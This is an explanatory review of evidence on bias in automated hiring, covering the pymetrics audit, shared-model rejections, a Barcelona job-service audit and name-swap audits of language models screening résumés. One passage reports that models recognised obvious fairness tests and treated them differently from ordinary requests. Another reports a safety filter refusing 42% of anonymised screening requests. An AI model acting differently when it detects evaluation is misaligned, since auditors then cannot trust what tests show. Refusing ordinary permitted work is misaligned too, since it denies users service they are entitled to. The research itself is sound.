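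Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap that exists in every job. Suppose one model recommends 70% of White and 50% of Black applicants, and another, for a more selective job, recommends 40% and 28%. Both models fail the four-fifths rule because the rate for Black applicants is less than 80% of the rate for White applicants. But if 900 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the less selective job and 700 of 1,000 White applicants apply for the more selective one, the pooled rates are almost equal, at 47.8% for Black applicants and 49.0% for White applicants.

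Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. In each position they compared a group with whichever racial group had the highest selection rate there. They also corrected for the number of tests, because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction they used finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest of the *m* p-values is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and treats only the *k* results with the smallest p-values as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%.

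| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction | Share of the group's applications going to the corrected set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

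The 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications, 39,986 of them, that went to the 82 positions with adverse impact. It does not mean that a quarter of Black applicants lost a recommendation because of their race. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the rate of the most-recommended group, 11,513 more applications would have been recommended, about 7% of all those Black applicants submitted. The shortfall for Asian applicants was larger, at 29,320, because far more of them applied.

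Across the 82 positions, Black applicants trailed the best-placed group by an average of 29 percentage points, calculated by dividing the shortfall by the number of applications. These positions drew an average of almost 490 applications each from Black applicants, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the gaps.

The gaps between men and women were much smaller. The models recommended 55.7% of men and 55.1% of women. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one showed it against men.

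### Why gaps remained after the vendor tried to remove them

The vendor, pymetrics, seems to have made a real attempt to prevent this. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report that the company said it tested candidate models against the four-fifths rule before release and retrained them where necessary. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the auditors inspected seven models and found that training did constrain them to avoid adverse impact. The audit was not fully independent, since pymetrics funded it and four pymetrics employees co-wrote the published version by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told HR Dive that the result was a surprise because pymetrics had looked like "an example of best practice".

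A model can pass such a check and fail later because the applicants differ from the people it was checked on. Before release, a vendor can only use game records it already has. If the applicants for a particular job play differently from that sample, the selection rates will differ too, and a small change could make a model that passed with a ratio of 0.81 fail. Some of the racial gap could also reflect differences in country or schooling. Only 16% of applicants in the data said they lived in the United States, and more than half gave no country, so "Asian" covers people applying in India as well as Asian Americans. Nobody has yet tested these explanations on the pymetrics data.

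These results give the Inevitability claim mixed support. A vendor can correct its models, pass its own tests and still produce large disparities in some jobs. But after correction for multiple tests, about nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact against Black applicants, even though every model had learned from a client's existing staff. Many of these positions could still have smaller gaps, which the rule tolerates. Without uncorrected models for comparison, it's impossible to tell how much bias the vendor removed.

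The study also doesn't trace the gaps to past hiring. A firm's past hiring could plausibly affect its applicants' scores, given how pymetrics chose its positive examples. To test this, researchers would need to know the race of the employees whose data trained each model and check whether models trained on mostly White workforces produced wider gaps. Bommasani and colleagues report no such comparison.

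The data also lack race for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make them undercount adverse impact. That is probably right for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. They also have no measure of who would have done well in the job, so they can't say whether the models were good at finding such people. Bana suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants through the screen to see how they fare.

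The researchers also did not see whom the employers hired. They treat a missing recommendation as a likely rejection because a typical position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. Human recruiters did not screen applicants for the same jobs, so recruiters might have produced wider or narrower gaps. There is no evidence on whether pymetrics later retrained its models on people whom earlier models had recommended.

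The records end in 2022, the year another company acquired pymetrics. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. Bommasani and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that vendors now build new tools on language models and agents. Game scores from 2022 may be of little use for judging these tools.

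### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. It can harm applicants even when every group has the same selection rate.

Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 40% of them. If the employers decide independently, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers use the same model and cut-off, 40% are rejected by all three. Applicants receive 1.2 rejections on average in both cases, but with a shared model the same 40% receive all of them.

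Most of the employers in the pymetrics data used different models, but the models had a lot in common. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so a bad performance counted in every application the person made to a pymetrics client during that time. If two models gave similar weight to the same features, they would tend to reject the same people.

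Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If rejections were independent and occurred at the data's average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with well under 1% if rejections were independent. This second figure has attracted the most attention, but it describes only about 20 of 522 people. About 84% of applicants applied to a single position, so they could not have been rejected from several in these data.

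A person who applies to two pymetrics clients gets the same score twice only if both clients use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 142 pairs of employers that shared a model, out of roughly 12,000 possible pairs. In those cases, one company's workforce may have determined who was judged suitable for another company's job. Some press accounts have made the overlap sound more complete than it was. Lichtenberg, for example, writes that anyone who applies to two clients gets the same score from both.

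The researchers also reran 495 models on 939 randomly chosen applicants to see what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job in the economy, so the researchers then restricted each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced. Under this restriction, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

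Correlated rejections don't prove a shared mistake, because competent recruiters working separately would also tend to turn down the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of monoculture without a measure of applicants' quality. To check their method, they looked at an earlier correspondence test, an experiment that sends employers matched fictitious applications, and found no excess of applicants rejected everywhere. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the test's designers made the applications equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones.

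Whether the rejections were mistaken also matters for the moral argument. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrariness alone is not usually what makes a decision wrong. An employer who rejects people for a silly reason denies them one job, and the next employer may have a different reason, silly or good. But when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, one bad reason can shut a person out of much of the job market. Equalising selection rates between groups would not prevent this, since a model can treat groups equally and still misjudge the same individuals everywhere.

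The argument applies to pymetrics only if its models rejected people for bad reasons. If the games measure something that matters for the jobs, repeated rejection may be harsh, but it isn't arbitrary. Without a test of validity, we can't tell whether they do.

### A public job service in Barcelona

Pooled figures also hid gaps in a system where people and software shared the work. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the job service of Barcelona's city council using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired a candidate with a vacancy. The service's analysts searched for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, reviewed the profiles it returned, and drew up shortlists for employers.

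Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. In jobs paying less than €15,000 a year, men and women were shortlisted at nearly the same rate. In jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men were shortlisted, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.83 in better-paid jobs. Women were shortlisted at a slightly higher rate than men in part-time jobs, but at 0.76 times the men's rate in full-time jobs.

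The overall gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates halved over the same period, from roughly 18% to 9%, which would shrink any gap measured in points. But that alone would have left a gap of a little over 3 points, so women's relative position also improved. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining a model or intervening to bring this about, and could not tell whether the process had become fairer or the mix of candidates had changed.

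The audit provides little evidence about learned models. TalentClue would not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, so it is unclear whether the platform learned from past outcomes. Analysts could also filter candidates directly by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did. The data include no qualifications or work experience, and Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the candidate pool. The audit does show that a gap between groups can narrow considerably in a working system, though the cause in this case is unknown.

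### Automated screening compared with recruiters

Neither the pymetrics data nor the Barcelona audit can show whether automation made things worse, because that requires a comparison with what employers did before or would have done instead. Autor and Scarborough (2004) made an early comparison of this kind in *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studying a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a job test over the course of a year. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, as they commonly do on standardised tests, which could have led the stores to hire fewer of them.

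Autor and Scarborough found that a hiring test had no measurable effect on minority hiring, while the median time that new workers stayed rose by more than 10%. The gains were equally large for minority and other workers. They suggest that managers learned more about individuals from the test but, on average, nothing new about groups. If informal screening already gave minority applicants somewhat lower ratings, a test with the same average difference would change which members of each group got jobs but not how many.

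Autor and Scarborough think the share of minority hires most likely stayed the same because neither method was biased. It could also have stayed the same if both were equally biased, in which case the test would have preserved an old disparity while making it look more scientific. Either way, unequal scores did not lead to a more unequal workforce. The gaps in the pymetrics data may likewise have replaced gaps of a similar size.

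Some comparisons have found narrower gaps. Cowgill's algorithm raised interview rates for non-traditional candidates, such as people without a referral. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci's *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry, where using AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants in some cases. Part of the change came from the applicants, because the gap between men's and women's application completion rates shrank. The rest came from the evaluators. They rated women lower when they assessed applicants without help, but the difference disappeared when they could see the AI's scores, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023).

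In a later experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and drew 3,296 applicants. Of these, 1,019 completed a recorded interview, answering set questions with no interviewer present. Recruiters and a commercial AI tool both scored these interviews. The AI tool rated women and underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic applicants) higher than the recruiters did, and rated men, White and Asian applicants lower.

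| | Everyone scored | Recruiters' top quarter | AI tool's top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

In the AI tool's top tenth of candidates, 42% were men and 42% were minorities. The recruiters' top tenth isn't a useful comparison because so many candidates tied that it contains the same people as their top quarter.

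Women were 41% of the people scored and 52% of the AI tool's top quarter, so men were selected at about 0.64 times the rate of women, which would count as adverse impact against men. On the recruiters' list, women were selected at about 0.85 times the rate of men, which would not count as adverse impact. The tool's selection rates were further from equal than the recruiters', in the opposite direction. The tool may have corrected the recruiters' prejudice or introduced a new bias, depending on which candidates were better, so more women on the shortlist does not necessarily mean less bias.

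Avery and colleagues looked at the LinkedIn profiles of about 80% of applicants a year later. Candidates whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role. The figure for recruiters' scores was 3.9 points, and it fell to about one point once the AI score was taken into account. This is some evidence in favour of the AI tool, but finding a new job depends on other employers' decisions as well as on ability. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same platform at the time, so some of those employers may have used the same scores.

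Requiring a recorded interview led more women than men to drop out. In the control group, which had no interview, 85% of applicants confirmed that they wanted to continue, with no difference between men and women. Only 40% completed a recorded interview, and women's completion rate was 5.1 points below men's. The drop was just as steep among applicants with the strongest résumés. Being recorded seems to have deterred applicants more than being evaluated by AI, since telling them that AI would score them lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. An employer that adopts both recorded interviews and AI scoring therefore loses some women before scoring starts, though it gains some afterwards.

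Results may also depend on how recruiters use a tool's advice. Bommasani and colleagues cite research by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis at a large company with many sites, where people made more discriminatory decisions with algorithmic recommendations than without them.

In other recent experiments, AI conducted the interviews and people made the decisions. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two of these on the hiring platform micro1, where two of the team work. In the first, 1,108 candidates for junior technical jobs completed an AI interview, and a randomly chosen half of the recruiters' files included a report on the interview. Hiring managers who did not know which files had included a report then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen from résumés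 alone. Recruiters with the report picked people with weaker résumé scores and stronger demonstrated skills.

An interview can reveal ability that the easily counted signals on a résumé miss, which bears on Xiao's worry about credentials. In the platform's past data, the interview reports improved predictions most for junior candidates, who have the least to put on a résumé. However, about 75% of the people invited never completed the interview.

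*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruiting firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a person. They were also more likely to start work and to stay for at least a month. The 2026 version of the paper adds that the people hired were no less productive.

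In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by people. The survey measured how applicants felt they were treated, and the higher offer rate is an average over all applicants, so neither figure shows that a gap in hiring closed. Unlike a pymetrics model, the voice agent asked the questions and left the scoring to recruiters. This matters for the Inevitability claim because the agent did not need to learn from past hires who was suitable.

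## Do language models repeat past discrimination when they screen résumés?

A language model can score résumés without having learned from the employer's records. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of general text. They then use preference training, in which people or other models compare its answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. The pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied each learned from one client's staff, but a general language model learns from labels such as "was hired" only if someone trains it further on a firm's data.

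Historical disparities could still reach the model through what people have written about jobs, names and schools. Preference training may counteract this, since developers use it partly to discourage discriminatory answers. Language models are therefore a test of a broader version of the Inevitability claim, in which past inequality influences the model through the wider culture. Most of the recent evidence on names that signal race and gender goes against this version. The evidence on schools and writing style is more limited, but it supports Xiao's view more.

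### The human benchmark

Researchers usually measure hiring discrimination with correspondence tests. They send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of the applicant's group, usually the name. If the gap in replies is too large to be due to chance, it must come from that signal.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest US test of this kind that audits of language models use as a benchmark. The researchers sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, and employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black applicants. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, which made the average contact rates for men and women equal.

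The racial gap also differed between firms. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. The gap varied little with which outside company ran a firm's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between firms.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave this test to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview, considering one applicant at a time.

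Only the pairs that get two different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, which is the gap in percentage points. To check that it isn't chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

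χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here the result is about 186, and chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

They ran a similar test for gender on 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs per model. The table shows each gap in percentage points and the group it favours.

| Model | Applicants advanced in the race test | Racial gap | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
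| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.12, White names | 1.92, men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | No clear gap | 5.80, women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.61, Black names | 1.85, women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 3.01, Black names | 0.84, women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.70, Black names | 0.41, women |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | No clear gap | 0.53, women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 0.37, Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | No clear gap | 0.68, women |
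| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 1.04, Black names | 2.12, women |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 0.40, Black names | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1.04, Black names | 0.63, women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.67, Black names | 0.18, women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1.60, Black names | 0.67, women |

Only the 2023 model favours White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favour Black names and four show no clear gap. The racial gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma are not statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested.

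Gao and colleagues write that the 2023 model's racial gap is larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. The model's gap is about the same size as the 2.1-point human gap that Kline and colleagues report. The human and model gaps are hard to compare because the employers contacted a quarter of applicants and the model advanced nearly all of them. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10% of Black-named and 8% of White-named applicants. The human benchmark had no average gender gap, so neither the old preference for men nor the newer one for women matches it.

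Most of these gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. The exception is the gender gap for Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79. An employer who relied on the model would therefore show adverse impact against men.

The choice of model affected an applicant's chances far more than the name did. In the race test, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants and GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. GPT-oss-120b advanced 45% in the gender test, which used the same prompt and advertisements, and Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. In the race test, it gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, or 12%, but favored Black and White names almost equally often, so its decisions about individuals could be erratic even without a racial gap overall.

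Gao and colleagues suggest that preference training reversed the bias. In their account, the earliest model reproduced the patterns in its training text, later ones overcorrected, and the newest are moving towards neutrality. The OpenAI models fit this account, going from a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 in favour of Black names and then to no clear gap. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, does not fit, because it has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Only one model dates from before 2024, so the evidence for a trend is weak. Gao and colleagues also did not compare the same model before and after preference training, which would test their explanation directly.

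### Why the audits disagree

Other audits have reached conflicting conclusions. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists some that found favouritism towards women and minorities and others that found penalties for minorities, although all of them asked models to judge one application at a time. Some differences come from how researchers group people. For example, An and colleagues found higher scores for women's names and lower scores for Black men's names, so a single average for Black applicants would have hidden part of the result.

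Vohra and Ravikiran suspected that the results depended on how the question was asked. In an earlier audit of charitable aid decisions, models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. To test whether the same happened in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran put 40 names on each of 12 résumés and had five current models rate them from 1 to 5, decide whether to shortlist them, and rank them in sets of four. They did the same with loan applications and medical cases.

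Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple tests. In the shortlisting decisions, the Black–White gap was 0.2 points, well within the range of chance. The test would probably have detected a gap of half a point, so a small sample can't explain why it missed gaps of the size that Gao and colleagues found in several models. Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both audits, favoured Black names by about a point in Gao and colleagues' audit. It leaned the same way in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, but too slightly to rule out chance.

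The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names seemed to. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place. That is nearly twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, though the data can't establish that the effect of order is actually larger. If an audit happened to list White names first more often, the auditors could mistake the effect of order for an effect of race.

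Vohra and Ravikiran almost made this kind of error themselves. When they reworded the instructions for some of the résumés, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. A flaw in their schedule had put the Black names on weaker résumés. When they compared scores for the same résumés, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

Models may also behave differently in an obvious test. They ranked four applications equal every time when the applications differed only in the race suggested by the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, they described 89% of both kinds of set as a test of fairness or bias. These ties are weak evidence of how models treat real applicants, whose résumés are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore rely on sets in which the applications also differ in quality, which the models described as a fairness test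 only 2% of the time.

Forcing a model to choose between equally qualified candidates can also create a gap between groups. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of such candidates. When a model had to pick one, it generally chose women over men and Black candidates over White ones, and it chose White men least often. The pattern varied with the job and the model, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Few candidates on a real shortlist are exactly equal, so a preference that works as a tie-breaker would change fewer outcomes than these forced choices suggest.

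Results from other countries are just as mixed. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 anonymised résumés into the standard Japanese format and prompted five models in Japanese. The same candidates scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale with women's names than with men's. Women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, so models that reproduced the country's past would have favoured men. The preference for women appeared for managers and doctors as well as for nurses and secretaries.

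An instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference in the Japanese test. Removing the names eliminated nearly all the effect, but it led GPT-4o's safety filter to refuse 42% of the requests.

In India, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or surnames associated with protected castes. It also cites an Indian study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another, using interview transcripts, that found no significant effect of caste. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that ranks candidates by how closely their text matches a job description. The researchers added signals of gender, age, residence, language or disability to the profiles of 100 invented candidates. Scores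 and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, one of them even for profiles with no added signal. Six of the seven researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which has an interest in the answer.

A model can also summarize a résumé, and a busy recruiter may read the summary in place of the original. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how an applicant's name changes these summaries. An audit of yes-or-no answers would miss this kind of bias. It could matter a good deal if recruiters follow biased recommendations, as an experiment cited by Roy and colleagues suggests they do.

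Results vary so much that a finding for one model and prompt may not hold for another. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that any system that learns from human text must inherit discrimination against Black applicants and women. Several recent models show no clear gap, and any gaps Gao and colleagues found in models released since 2024 ran in the opposite direction from past discrimination.

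### What a name test leaves out

Because a correspondence test varies only the name, it is well suited to detecting discrimination. It is less suited to testing Xiao's theory, which concerns features the test holds constant, such as elite degrees, referrals and standard language.

Suppose a model ignores names but advances 90% of applicants who have a degree from a well-known university and 20% of everyone else. In the earlier example, 270 of group A's 1,000 applicants had such a degree, compared with 130 of group B's. The model would advance 389 people from A and 291 from B. The ratio is 0.75, which counts as adverse impact, yet a name test would find no gap. A name test would also miss a preference for unbroken careers, because both résumés in a pair have the same work history.

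Researchers have studied educational prestige less than race and gender. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) covers all three in a US context. According to *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), that study found that bias towards prestigious education persisted even where preference training had reduced demographic bias. Xiao's theory would predict this pattern if developers correct only the biases that people test for.

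This evidence falls short of proof because a degree can indicate an applicant's skills, so some weight on education may be justified. A model would treat privilege as merit only if it gave the degree more weight than it warrants as evidence of skill. Measuring the excess requires knowing how people with and without the degree perform in the job.

Language is another signal that names don't capture. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit that also reviews research on hiring, cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. Hofmann and colleagues reported this evidence in *Nature* in 2024, finding that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Vohra and Ravikiran note that models respond more favorably when a prompt states a person's group than when it only implies it. If so,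 a name test may understate the bias applicants face because of how they write. The medical audit also cites a finding that models can still infer applicants' identity from résumés stripped of identifying details.

### Where the 72.45% figure comes from

Xiao's cited figures for elite universities (72.45% of generated roles against 8.56% in real data) come from a 2024 paper by Gupta and Ranjan. They asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent profiles of people in various jobs at Google, Meta and Microsoft, and counted how often the education section named Stanford, MIT, Harvard or Berkeley. The comparison figure came from LinkedIn profiles.

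The percentages are consistent with the 432 profiles that the models generated, since 313 out of 432 is 72.45%. However, only four universities, all American, count as elite, and the people are staff at three technology companies. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* repeats the 8.56% but describes it as the universities' share of "real enrolment", which is a different quantity.

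Even when reported correctly, the gap doesn't show that the models would estimate that most engineers at Google went to these universities. If 3% of a company's engineers attended Stanford and no other university accounted for more than 2%, a model that had accurate figures and always gave the single most likely answer would name Stanford every time, so 100% of its profiles would be elite. The figure is good evidence of a stereotype in the technology workers these models invent, but not of how the models would screen applicants.

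### Do the scores track qualifications?

A model that chose candidates at random could pass an audit for equal treatment, so Castleman and colleagues tested whether models can recognise the better candidate. They used language models to write a résumé that met the requirements of a real job advertisement. Then they made a stronger version by adding one, two or three of the preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing required ones. They gave the model being tested two versions, and it could choose one or declare them equal.

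The table covers four of the nine models and gives the share of pairs in which each chose the better candidate. Each range covers résumés written by two different models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

A random pick would be right half the time. The low scores on close pairs are less alarming than they look, because most errors came from rating the two candidates equal, and the models picked the weaker candidate much less often. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, about two-thirds of errors were picks of the weaker candidate. A model that often rates candidates equal is still a poor screener when hundreds of similar applicants compete for a few interviews.

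Performance fell by 9 percentage points on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés from an online forum. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer and larger ones generally did better, so current models may well do better still. Roy and colleagues also found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did.

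The models chose correctly in 85% of pairs that differed in an educational credential, and in 81% of those that differed in a soft skill such as curiosity. The difference is consistent with Xiao's argument that software favours whatever is easiest to count, but it is small. The test takes the advertisement's requirements as given, so a model could score perfectly and still exclude capable people if the employer had asked for a degree that the work doesn't need.

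### Models that prefer their own prose

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, which gives screening models a new irrelevant signal to reward. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had seven models each write their own versions, then asked each model to choose between its version and the original. After controlling for content quality, they measured a bias against human writing of 67% to 82% for the major models.

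The evidence is less clear on whether models favour their own prose over that of other models. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own prose to Llama 3.3's, and had a weaker preference for its own over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own prose over other models', so part of what Xu and colleagues call self-preference may be a preference for machine-written prose in general.

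They then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If the usual chance were 20%, theirs would be about 25% to 32%. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or pooling its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

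This unearned advantage looks like merit, but it doesn't necessarily reproduce a historical disparity, because it goes to whoever uses the right tool. A free chatbot might even help applicants who never learned the approved way of writing. Among people who write without help, however, there is some reason to expect the advantage to follow past disparities. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* describes a comparison of more than 150,000 college applicants' essays with over 25,000 generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The generated essays most resembled those of privileged men. If screening models give higher scores to prose like their own, applicants who already write that way could benefit without using a chatbot, though neither study tested this.

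Xu and colleagues also warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which the styles that dominant models favor become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring and make applicants more alike. This is conjecture, and it depends on the advantage persisting from one round to the next. If applicants learned which style the models favor, they could all adopt it, and nobody would have an advantage.

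## When do a firm's hiring decisions distort its own future data?

A firm's hiring decisions distort its future data when it can learn how applicants perform only by hiring them, and then retrains its model on the results. Retraining can correct a model that overrates a group, because the firm hires from that group and sees the disappointing results. But if the model underrates a group, the firm stops hiring from it and gets no results that could correct the mistake. In mathematical models and simulations, this can keep a gap between groups open indefinitely, but fairly small changes to the assumptions close it.

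### One cycle of scoring, hiring and retraining

The distortion comes from selective labels, meaning that the firm has no outcomes for the people it turned away. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have turned up for trial. The court's records therefore reflect the judges' choices as well as the defendants' behaviour. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that this also makes a new system hard to evaluate, because the test data come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

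In hiring, the problem can return every year. The firm hires the applicants the model scores highest, supervisors rate them, and the firm trains the next model on those ratings. In the earlier worked example, the employer fills 402 jobs each year from 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, with 300 able people in each group. The model's only feature is the applicant's group, and its score for a group is the share of that group's most recent hires whom supervisors rated able. The supervisors overlook 20% of B's able hires, so the first model's score is 87.3% for A and 75.6% for B.

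| Year | Score for A | Score for B | Group that gets the jobs | Share of hires rated able |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87.3% | 75.6% | A | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 75.6% | B | 24% |
| 3 and after | 30% | 24% | A | 30% |

Within two years, hiring showed that both starting scores were far too high. B's new score of 24% is too low, but the firm will never find this out, because from the third year on it hires only from A. Even if the firm replaced every supervisor with a perfectly fair one, B's score would stay at 24%, because the new supervisors would have nobody from B to rate.

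If the supervisors had been fair from the start, the first model would have favoured B, by 94.5% to 87.3%, and two years of the same cycle of hiring and retraining would have brought both scores to the true 30%. Retraining is harmful here only because it preserves the supervisors' error. A real model has many features and would still pick some people from B, so retraining would usually correct more of its mistakes than it does here.

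### Why the firm's own checks may miss it

An employer might check for this problem by comparing the share of able applicants it hires from each group. In the original example, it hired 80% of the able applicants in A and 40% in B. But the firm doesn't know which of the people it rejected were able. If it counts only the people it hired, it finds that it hired 100% of the able people in both groups, and the 40-point gap disappears. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that this measure always gives a gap of zero when it covers only accepted people. Two other common fairness measures can also give zero when the true gap is larger. Selection rates don't have this weakness, because calculating them only requires knowing who was hired and who was rejected.

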